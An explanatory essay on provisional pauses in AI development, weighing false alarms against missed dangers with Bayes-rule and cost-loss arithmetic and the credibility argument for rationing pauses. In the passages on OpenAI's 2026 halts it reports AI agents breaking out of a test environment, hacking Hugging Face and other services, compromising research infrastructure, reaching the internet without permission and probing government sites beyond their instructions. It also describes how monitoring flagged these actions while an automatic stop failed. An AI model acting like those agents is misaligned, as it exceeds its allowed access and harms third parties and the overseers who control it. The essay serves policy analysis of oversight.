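# False alarms and repeated provisional pauses in AI development: their costs and how to limit them

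## What a provisional AI pause is and how false alarms arise

A provisional pause in AI development is a temporary halt to the training of an AI model, and sometimes to its use. A developer or an authority imposes the pause on preliminary evidence of danger, while investigators find out whether the danger is real. Training is the long computation that gives a model its abilities, and it can produce abilities that nobody planned. Some of these, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons, could do great harm. A developer that waits for proof of such an ability may get it too late, but stopping at every warning sign will sometimes mean pausing when there is no danger, which is a false alarm.

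No international regime for such pauses exists, and no international body has ordered one. There are proposals, and some companies have halted their own work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was still only proposing a US law that would let a regulator block the release of a model it found too dangerous. A week earlier, the chief scientist of its rival OpenAI had suggested a shared ceiling on model capability, but no agreement or rule came with the suggestion, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

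*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research. Other developers are notified and pause similar work. Investigators then contain the model and look for the reason it failed, the developer adds safeguards, and training resumes only once the model meets set safety thresholds. Versions of the scheme range from voluntary to legally required. Developers pause "whenever, and each time" a model fails, so repeated pauses are part of the design. Because competitors stop too, a false alarm from one mistaken test result could halt similar work at several companies at once.

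A failed test is only preliminary evidence, so a confirmation review must then establish whether the suspected danger exists. If the reviewers need more time and the authority extends the halt on the same grounds, the extension is a renewal. If a different finding triggers another halt, that is a new pause, even if it affects the same model a week later. The distinction matters because a limit on renewals does not limit new pauses, so an authority that has used up its renewals has a motive to present an old suspicion as a new one. Several pauses in succession on the same model, developer or country are serial pauses.

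Three kinds of rules might restrain serial pauses. A renewal cap limits how often or how long an authority may extend one pause. A cooling-off period sets a minimum time before the authority may pause the same target again. An escalating evidence requirement demands stronger or newer evidence, or a larger majority, for each further pause than for the last.

Many delays fall outside the definition. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to the article, Amodei said that neither a safety incident nor a reasonable concern about one had caused the delay. A delay like this can be wasteful or wise, but it can't be a false alarm because there is no specific suspicion for a review to confirm.

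### How a pause can end

If a confirmation review finds that the danger is real, the work stays stopped, continues under tighter restrictions, or resumes after the developer fixes the problem. The pause is a false alarm only if the review finds that the danger was never there.

From the outside, a false alarm and a successful fix look almost the same. In both cases, training stops for some weeks and then restarts without disaster. Anyone who counts every uneventful restart as a false alarm will therefore count too many. This could itself do harm if people respond less to warnings when they believe earlier ones were false (the cry-wolf effect). The cry-wolf effect is different from alarm fatigue, in which people become less responsive because there are so many alarms, whether true or false.

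OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in the first half of 2026. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long stretches, and the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. To fix this, OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The alarm was correct, and the pause applied to use of the model, not to training.

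Some pauses end without a clear verdict. Tests can show that a model has a capability, but a failure to find one may only mean that the testers didn't look hard enough. If the developer retrains the model during the review, the original question stays open unless someone keeps and tests the version that raised the suspicion. The developer may also drop the model. Counting all these unresolved cases as false alarms makes the warnings look worse than they were, while leaving them out of the tally misses some false alarms that nobody managed to identify.

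Pausing in response to an alarm can be a good decision even if the alarm turns out to be false. Someone who leaves a building when the smoke detector goes off has acted sensibly even if the cause was burnt toast.

### Why good tests still give many false alarms

When real danger is rare, even an accurate test produces more false alarms than true ones. The following numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results come out like this:

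| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The test flags 116 models, and 18 of them are dangerous. In the form of Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%.

That is about 5.4 false alarms for every true one. Even a decent test produces this ratio when there are 49 harmless models for each dangerous one, because the small share of harmless models it wrongly flags still outnumbers the dangerous models it catches.

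The table gives two error figures that people often confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that the test wrongly flags, here 98 out of 980, or 10%. The false-alarm ratio is the share of all alarms that are false, here 98 out of 116, or about 84.5%. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the test wrongly flags only one harmless model in ten, while a politician can truthfully say that more than four in five pauses were unnecessary. The false-positive rate describes the test alone, but the false-alarm ratio also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of models were dangerous and the test stayed the same, about 69% of flags would be correct.

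A stricter test would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous models. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate from 10% to 2% but also cuts detection from 90% to 60%. Among the 1,000 models, false alarms would fall from 98 to about 20, and about 38% of flagged models would be dangerous. But the test would miss eight dangerous models instead of two. Alaga and Schuett faced this trade-off when defining what it should mean to fail an evaluation. They wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also thought it crucial not to miss dangerous models. They left the balance as an open question.

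A confirmation review helps because it is a second test. If it were as accurate as the first test and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would uphold about 16 of the 18 true flags and about 10 of the 98 false ones. About 62% of the upheld flags would then be true. So a review can clear most of the false alarms, though in this example it also wrongly clears nearly two dangerous models. But a provisional pause, by definition, comes before the review, so the false alarms will already have caused pauses by the time they are cleared.

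Repeated reviews also make a false alarm more likely. If each review has a 10% false-positive rate, the chance that twelve independent reviews of harmless models all come back clean is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. At that rate, monthly reviews would wrongly stop a careful developer in most years.

It is optimistic to assume that the errors are independent. If a test has a flaw that makes it misjudge one developer's whole family of models, the average will still be 1.2 false alarms per twelve reviews, but some developers will have none and others will have several. A developer that is paused repeatedly because of such correlated errors might well see the pauses as persecution.

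### OpenAI's halts from July to October 2026

The fullest real series of pauses comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, after discovering that AI agents (models that act through software tools) had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

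OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18. Right after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a narrower way of executing code and reviewed the workloads individually, so this halt has no single end date. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It spent that time hardening its research systems, attacking them to find weak points (red-teaming) and extending its monitoring. Shepparton News reported that the company did not answer questions about when the two weeks began. Smaller-scale training and work on products for customers continued throughout.

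The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its internal safety rules. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI based this on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, and said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On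 September 1, 25 days later, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

Of all the halts in the series, this one comes closest to a provisional pause in the strict sense. OpenAI suspected a danger, paused, gathered more evidence and then concluded that the danger was real. That conclusion did not stop the model permanently, because OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards were strong enough for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI developed the model, investigated the danger and made both judgments itself.

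The next halt came in September. According to OpenAI's own report, which IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes at length, an agent in a training run reached the public internet on September 20 when it should have had no access. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any operation of them with tools. Before a restart, it required further red-teaming and proof that it had closed the gap. Press accounts disagree about the trigger. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to September 2, which is probably a slip for the 20th. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) ties the halt to incidents over the summer, in which agents searching federal websites went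 beyond their instructions.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It counts the pause as 11 days, which fits a start on September 20, when it stopped the single run. The wider pause began later, by September 25 at the latest, so it lasted between six and 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems and repaired the further weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the campaign also produced evidence that existing protections worked. OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier training. OpenAI itself judged that these measures were enough, as Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) points out. In a separate pilot review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several other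 weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

One part of the September halt never ended. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. The gap in the network was real, and OpenAI fixed it, but nobody is now likely to learn whether more training would have corrected the model's behaviour.

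The Los Angeles Times counted the September halt as the second in three months. By the definitions above there were at least three pauses, because the suspicion about Astra and the September incident each brought new grounds. The long hold on the largest run is more like a renewal of the July pause for one project, though this is debatable because OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in its August post. If one company's voluntary halts are this hard to count, a treaty that capped renewals would need much sharper definitions.

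OpenAI imposed all of these halts on itself. Real incidents preceded the July and September halts, and the August suspicion about Astra held up. These were therefore repeated pauses, not false alarms, and we can't use them to estimate how often a regime that acted on weaker signs would be wrong. The US government's 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was not an international pause because it came from a single country. More halts at OpenAI are likely, since the company said in September that it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

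### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's procedures allow for false alarms, but on a much smaller scale than a company-wide halt. The August post describes a monitoring system in which automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

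So the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to carry on. An alert that staff can't explain has the same effect as a confirmed one, at least for a while, and some of the resulting pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. The August 7 decision followed the same logic on a larger scale, as the company acted because it could not rule out the danger. The rule remains practical because it normally stops one activity rather than a whole research programme. The monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and every use of Astra with tools inside the company.

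These arrangements did not work well when they were tested in September. The monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, Exame reported. An automatic stop that staff were relying on had failed to trigger, which caused confusion, and they eventually shut the run down by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The alert was true, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether it had the top priority that starts the 30-minute clock. If it did, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

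OpenAI presumably keeps a log of these alerts and how each one turned out. That log would be the closest thing anyone has to a measured false-alarm ratio for halts in AI training, but neither the August post nor the September 1 post on Astra includes a figure.

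## The case for pausing every time the evidence warrants it

Suppose OpenAI published that log, and it showed 19 false alarms for every true one. Defenders of unlimited pausing would say that this ratio alone can't show that the company pauses far too often, as many people would conclude, because it leaves out what a pause costs and how much harm a missed danger does. They want an authority to pause development whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, however many pauses came before.

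The arithmetic behind this view comes largely from weather forecasting. The best-known defences of the view, by the writers Katja Grace and Scott Alexander, are about warnings in general. Applying them to pauses takes an extra step, because a pause stops work at once, while a warning does little harm until somebody acts on it.

### The cost-loss rule

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss that evacuating would avert, and C the cost of evacuating. If the governor does nothing, the expected loss is p × L, so evacuating is worthwhile when this is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

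For AI, suppose that a pause costs 5 units and averts a loss of 100 if the danger is real. These numbers are only an illustration, and the units don't matter because the rule depends on the ratio. The four possible outcomes cost:

| | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 5 |
| No pause | 0 | 100 |

The threshold is 5/100, so the authority should pause whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. L is the loss that the pause would avert, which may be less than the disaster's total loss. If the disaster would cause a loss of 200 and a pause has a 50% chance of preventing it, L is 100.

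We can calculate the acceptable number of false alarms from the same figures. Every pause loses 5, but one that catches a real danger also averts a loss of 100, for a net gain of 95. One true alarm therefore offsets 95/5 = 19 false ones, or L/C − 1 in general. At that ratio the policy only breaks even, since the 20 pauses together lose 100 and avert a loss of 100.

Grace makes the case with the fable of the shepherd boy in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, she writes, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the same story. An alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, while an attack would cost them three sheep at $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf if he thinks there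 is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, and the villagers should put up with as many as nine false alarms per wolf, rather than giving up after two or three as they do in the fable.

Evolution seems to have produced similar settings. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would lose the animal 10,000, so it should run if the chance of a lion is more than 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, and that this is normal. That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every noise is only just suspicious enough to justify running. Roulston and Smith point out that the share of false alarms depends on the spread of probabilities as well as on the threshold.

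An authority that pauses at 5% or more should therefore usually have fewer than 19 false alarms for each true one. The test in the earlier example had about 5.4. Its 116 pauses would cost 580 units and avert 1,800, a net gain of 1,220. The stricter version, with far fewer false alarms but more misses, would have a net gain of about 1,040, so on these numbers the less strict test is better.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of earlier pauses. If the tenth alarm indicates a 10% chance of danger, pausing has an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, just as it would have for the first alarm. A cap on pauses that blocked this one would lose an expected net benefit of 5. The cap would help only by blocking pauses below the threshold, which an authority following the rule wouldn't order anyway.

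The rule also favours small, quick pauses. Stopping one training run for an hour might cost 0.05 units. If that averted the same loss of 100, it would be worth doing at a probability of only 0.05%, or with up to 1,999 false alarms per true one. This helps to explain OpenAI's 30-minute rule. A halt across several companies needs much stronger evidence. If four developers each lost 5 units, the threshold would rise to 20%, or four false alarms per true one, unless the wider halt also averted more harm.

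### Why a run of false alarms says little about the next one

Even if the authority judges every probability correctly, long runs of false alarms will happen by chance. If each of 20 alarms independently has a 5% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are false is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An observer who saw such a run might well decide the authority was incompetent.

Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that when a danger grows over time, a string of failed warnings is no reason to ignore the next one. He imagines a patient who wants to try an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which.

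Alexander's other examples have the same structure. Some commentators argued that because Russia had not started a world war over earlier weapons deliveries to Ukraine, people who feared escalation had been proved wrong. Alexander compares the theory that each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk of a nuclear strike with the theory that the risk is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely and sees three deliveries pass safely should lower the probability of the 2% theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

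Alexander admits to making the mistake himself over whether Joe Biden had dementia. Opponents alleged it in 2020 and 2022, and Biden performed well in public both times, so Alexander dismissed the allegation when it returned in 2024. But he puts the risk for a man of Biden's age at about 4% a year, so there was roughly an 8% chance that Biden had developed dementia since Alexander last considered the question. Similarly, a wrong prediction that the elderly Fidel Castro will die this year is no reason to think that he will live forever. We should go back to the actuarial table, in which the risk of death rises every year.

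Alexander applies the reasoning from the drug trial to AI. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, some critics complained that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 computing operations, then 10^24, and were now worrying about 10^25. He argues that AI will probably become able to do serious damage at some level, so it makes sense to check at each step, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing. Grace says she isn't aware of anyone in AI safety having raised a false alarm about an earlier GPT model.

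A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one of the next 20 steps in AI capability will be dangerous, with each step equally likely, and a 10% chance that none will. The first step then has a 4.5% chance of being the dangerous one, just below the threshold for a pause. After ten safe steps, the chance that any danger lies ahead has fallen to 82%. But the chance that the next step is dangerous has risen to 8.2%, because fewer steps remain, so a pause is more worthwhile than it was at the start.

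The result depends heavily on the 90% starting estimate. Someone who starts out only 50% sure would put the risk at 2.5% for the first step and 3.3% for the next step after ten safe ones, and would never reach the threshold. So Alexander's argument is most persuasive to people who already expect dangerous AI fairly soon. It gives sceptics a reason not to treat past false alarms as proof of safety, but not a reason to pause.

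Alexander sets a limit of his own with a character called Penny Panic, who warns before every election that a Republican victory will bring dictatorship. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so her false alarms should count against her, by an amount that depends on how confident she was. Suppose we had given equal weight to her estimate of 90% and our own of almost zero, for a combined estimate of 45%. After three safe elections, that estimate should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, the three elections would hardly have changed her credibility.

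This distinction also answers part of the argument in *Don't "Pause" A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), which opposes a pause because doomsayers have so often been wrong. Bailey cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. The failure of Russell's confident forecast is a good reason to distrust other confident forecasts of doom, but a much weaker reason to distrust an authority that pauses on a 5% chance found by testing a particular model.

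### Why later pauses may matter most

Under a fixed limit, an authority that may pause a developer three times could use all three pauses on early models and have none left for the most capable ones. It could save them for later, but then it would have to ignore early alarms that were worth acting on.

The potential harm probably rises as well. If a later model could do four times as much harm, so that a pause averted 400 units, the threshold would fall to 1.25% and the acceptable number of false alarms would rise to 79. The authority should then be more willing to pause, just when the cap prevents it from doing so. But if a pause also cost four times as much, because more businesses depended on the models, the threshold would stay at 5%.

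OpenAI accepted the premise about rising risk when it wrote in its August post that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that if developers can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capability, the standards should come first. He called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but he did not discuss whether to limit how often, so his position supports the premise more than the conclusion.

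*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives a reason to expect early alarms to be the weak ones. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI first, and too early. Others rightly dismiss the alarm, then keep dismissing it out of habit as the technology changes. A legal cap on pauses would have a similar effect, because weak early alarms could use up the pauses before a stronger one came.

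### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the rule treats each alarm as a fresh event. When a test's errors are correlated, its tenth flag is weaker evidence than its first. Defenders reply that p should already reflect this. Suppose half of people believe that a flag from a new test means a 20% chance of danger, and half believe that it means nothing. The first flag then implies a 10% chance of danger, enough for a pause. After five false alarms in a row, the chance falls to 4.9%, and the authority should stop pausing on that test alone. A different test or a much more capable model could still justify the next pause, which a simple cap on the number of pauses would forbid.

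In practice, an authority might not lower its estimates so honestly, especially if doing so meant admitting that earlier pauses were mistakes. Grace recognises that anyone who only ever warns of small probabilities can excuse any number of false alarms, and she proposes keeping detailed records of predictions and scoring them. A pause regime would therefore need to publish a probability with every pause. If an authority claimed 20% each time and 20 independent alarms in a row proved false, outsiders could fairly conclude that it was exaggerating, because the chance of such a run would be only about 1% if its estimates were accurate. But it could take years to collect 20 pauses, and after three false alarms nobody could tell a sound 5% estimate from a worthless one. Developers also haven't published such probabilities so far. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out a critical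 level of capability in Astra, that could have meant 2% or 40%.

Another weakness is that the rule assumes people will obey the next pause as readily as the last. Roulston and Smith stress that the standard rule describes what people should do, and that real people may respond less after false alarms. Disobedience alone doesn't change the threshold. If half of all developers ignored every pause, the authority would lose half the benefit but also avoid half the cost, so 5% would still be the right cutoff. But the threshold does change if false alarms cause the disobedience, because each false alarm then makes later pauses less effective.

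Grace thinks people are wrong to react this way and that society should change the norm, because treating every unfulfilled warning as a disgrace frightens people out of reporting real risks. One reader agreed that we should try to change how people react, but replied that as long as they do overreact, there is a valid reason to save one's credibility for when it matters most. Trying to change the norm may be good advice for writers, but it isn't much help to an authority that needs governments to cooperate next month. Defenders have a better reply, which is that a cap on pauses would forbid any response to a later alarm once it had run out, when the fear was that nobody would respond. Anyone who wants a cap therefore has to show that the loss of trust would be worse than that.

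The hardest objection is that L, the averted loss, is difficult to estimate for AI. Palmer and Richardson say the rule works only if we can, in principle, put a number on the loss, even when it includes human suffering. Weather services can draw on past storms, but there has been no AI catastrophe to measure. If L is 20 units, the threshold is 25% and three false alarms per true one are acceptable. If L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.5% and 199 are acceptable. Someone who sets L high enough, for instance because they fear human extinction, could justify pausing on almost any suspicion.

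Defenders can reply that people who refuse to pause are also estimating the loss a pause would avert, L, even if they never state it. In the earlier example, a flagged model has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, so refusing a pause that costs 5 makes sense only if L is below about 32. Someone who puts L at 40 and someone who puts it at 1,000 should therefore both support the pause. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, on when to act against a growing epidemic, likewise includes costs in its decision rule even if they are not accurately known. Rough estimates are least useful for weak alarms, where people who disagree about L will also disagree about the pause.

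Even people who agree about how bad a disaster would be may lose different amounts from a false alarm. Another reader of Grace's post noted that an alarm might do the shepherd a hundredth of the harm a wolf would, but do his neighbours a tenth. He would then accept 99 false alarms and they would accept nine. By the twentieth, he would still have reason to call, but they would no longer have reason to come. A developer that loses weeks of work to protect the whole world is in the neighbours' position. Those who benefit from the pause could help pay for it, as the shepherd could pay his neighbours for their time.

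## The case for rationing pauses

Those who want to ration pauses doubt that people will keep obeying them after a series of false alarms. They think an authority starts with limited trust and loses some with every false alarm. If it calls pauses on weak evidence, developers may ignore it when strong evidence arrives, or governments may have abolished it by then.

This argument extends the cost-loss rule by adding a cost that the simple version leaves out. Weather researchers worked out how to do this two decades ago.

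### Roulston and Smith's model

The shepherd boy's mistake, Roulston and Smith suggest, may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. They therefore drop the assumption that everyone acts on a warning, and give people a compliance rate, q, which is the probability that they do. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected cost after a warning is

qC + (1 − q)pL

The first term is the cost of acting for those who comply, and the second is the expected loss for those who don't. If q never changes, the best threshold for issuing a warning is still C/L.

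The result changes if people are intolerant of false alarms, meaning that q falls as the share of false warnings rises. A lower threshold produces a larger share of false warnings, so Roulston and Smith make compliance depend on the threshold, w:

q = w^λ

Here λ measures intolerance. When λ is 0, everyone always complies. When λ is 1, compliance equals the warning threshold, so an authority that warns at 5% gets 5% compliance and one that waits for 60% gets 60%. When λ is 0.2, a 5% threshold gets about 55% compliance.

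The best threshold is now higher than C/L. Warnings at exactly C/L only break even, so dropping them loses almost nothing, and it makes people more likely to obey the stronger warnings that remain, which are much more valuable. The authority should keep raising the threshold until the value lost by dropping more warnings equals the value gained from better compliance.

The increase can be very large. In the simplest version, every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often and λ is 1. With C = 5 and L = 100, the best threshold is about 58%, instead of 5%. In another example, λ is 0.2 and acting costs only 1% of the potential loss. The best threshold is about 30%, which raises compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the expected cost by more than half. The UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith think imperfect compliance could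 justify that threshold, which looks far too high under the standard rule.

These gains depend on strong warnings being fairly common. When strong warnings are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and there are hardly any. AI may be in this position, since the test in the earlier example is right only 15.5% of the time. An authority with such a test and very intolerant developers would gain little by raising its threshold, and would need better tests or the power to enforce its orders.

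Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for convenience, and they say the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours, or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. The model also compares long-run policies, so an authority can't use it to estimate the harm from a third false alarm in a row.

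They advise forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people affected. A pause authority can't leave the decision to developers, and publishing its probabilities would probably help only partly. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) notes that people make better decisions when they know the probabilities, though still not the best possible ones.

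### Putting a price on lost trust

A simpler approach is to add the loss of trust directly to the costs of each outcome. Let K be the value of the future compliance that a false alarm destroys, and M the value of the credibility that a missed danger destroys. The four outcomes then cost:

| | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | C + K | C |
| No pause | 0 | L + M |

The expected cost of pausing is C + (1 − p)K, and the expected cost of not pausing is p(L + M). Pausing is therefore worthwhile when

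p > (C + K) / (L + K + M)

With C = 5 and L = 100 as before, and made-up values for K and M, the thresholds are:

| K | M | Threshold | Acceptable false alarms per true one | Pause if a flag is right 15.5% of the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 19 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 13.6% | 6.3 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5% | 7 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 20.8% | 3.8 | No |

If M is zero, the decision changes when K reaches about 12.4, or two and a half times the cost of the pause itself.

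A much smaller K is enough to change which test the authority should use. The less strict test in the earlier comparison had the higher net gain, but also about five times as many false alarms. Once K is above roughly 2.3, the stricter test is better. With K at 10, its net gain is about 850, compared with 240 for the less strict test.

K depends on the value of later pauses. Suppose they have a combined expected value of 200 units if everyone obeys. K is then 10 units if a false alarm lowers compliance by five percentage points, and 20 units if it lowers compliance by ten. K is therefore highest at the start, when most of the useful pauses are still to come, and zero for the last pause. This reasoning counts against demanding more evidence for each further pause, because it implies that the authority should require the most evidence at the beginning.

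K depends on what people believe happened. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers call the boy an alarmist when no wolf appears, although he had claimed only a 5% chance. People may also mistake a real danger that a developer fixed for a false alarm. If they made this mistake every time, K would apply to every pause, and with K at 10 and M at zero, the threshold would rise from 13.6% to 15%. Explanations can reduce the damage. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false, though she cautions that repeated false alarms are different.

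M stands for the trust lost when a danger is missed. Researchers on alarms call this trust reliance, meaning people's confidence that all is well when an alarm is silent. They distinguish it from compliance, which is how people respond when an alarm sounds and which false alarms damage (*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* credits the distinction to Meyer). M affects the threshold less than K does, because most models that trigger a weak alarm are harmless. With a K of 10, M would have to be 190 to bring the threshold back to 5%. A value that high is possible, since one catastrophe after an official all-clear could permanently discredit an authority.

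### Saving pauses for later

The researcher Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He argued that a willingness to pause will do far more good later, and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, may use up the chance to pause when it matters more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again.

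Bostrom adds that warnings can reduce credibility even if no pause follows. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe happens, the public may dismiss their later warnings too. An authority that used pauses sparingly but kept announcing weak suspicions might therefore preserve little credibility.

He thinks a pause improves safety most at a late stage, when researchers can study a highly capable system before its developer scales it up fully or releases it widely. This is a strong reason to save a pause meant to give researchers more time, but a weaker reason to ignore a specific suspicion about an early model, because that model could cause a disaster before the later pause begins.

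A developer that pauses alone also uses up its lead over competitors. Bostrom estimates that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. Six two-week pauses would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, even if every alarm were true. Better tests wouldn't solve this problem, but it would be solved if competitors paused at the same time.

Saving pauses for later makes sense only if people will still be willing to pause then. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that they may not be, because AI that can replace human workers could change the economy so much that plans made beforehand fail. Its author admits that job losses could also turn the public against AI and make a pause easier.

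K could even be negative if practice makes later pauses easier. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that one company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. Readers of *AI pause: the case for ASAP* disagreed about whether doing something once usually makes it easier to do again. They used Covid as the test case and couldn't agree on whether the world is now less prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2020.

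Some people want to prepare now to slow or pause AI development and decide later when to do so. Employees of AI companies took this position in their open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the wording let people sign even if they thought there wasn't yet enough evidence to slow down. Preparing this way uses up little trust, but it leaves open how much evidence should be required for a slowdown or pause.

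### Have AI safety advocates already cried wolf?

A new pause authority might not be fully trusted at first, because critics already accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. The accusation mixes claims that the warnings are false, too frequent, and self-serving. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) makes all three claims within a few paragraphs, but they have different implications for pauses.

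If AI poses no danger, no pause is justified, so there is nothing to ration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the safety fears "made up", and Chinese officials called them "fearmongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* is more moderate. It dismisses the extinction warnings as vague but treats cyberattacks and other misuse as serious enough to justify regulation. Someone with that view could support many provisional pauses. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it hard to argue that the cyber danger is made up.

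The complaint that supports rationing is that there are too many warnings. Jones says repeated alarms leave citizens unsure what to believe. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has said people are starting to discount the predictions because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world hasn't ended.

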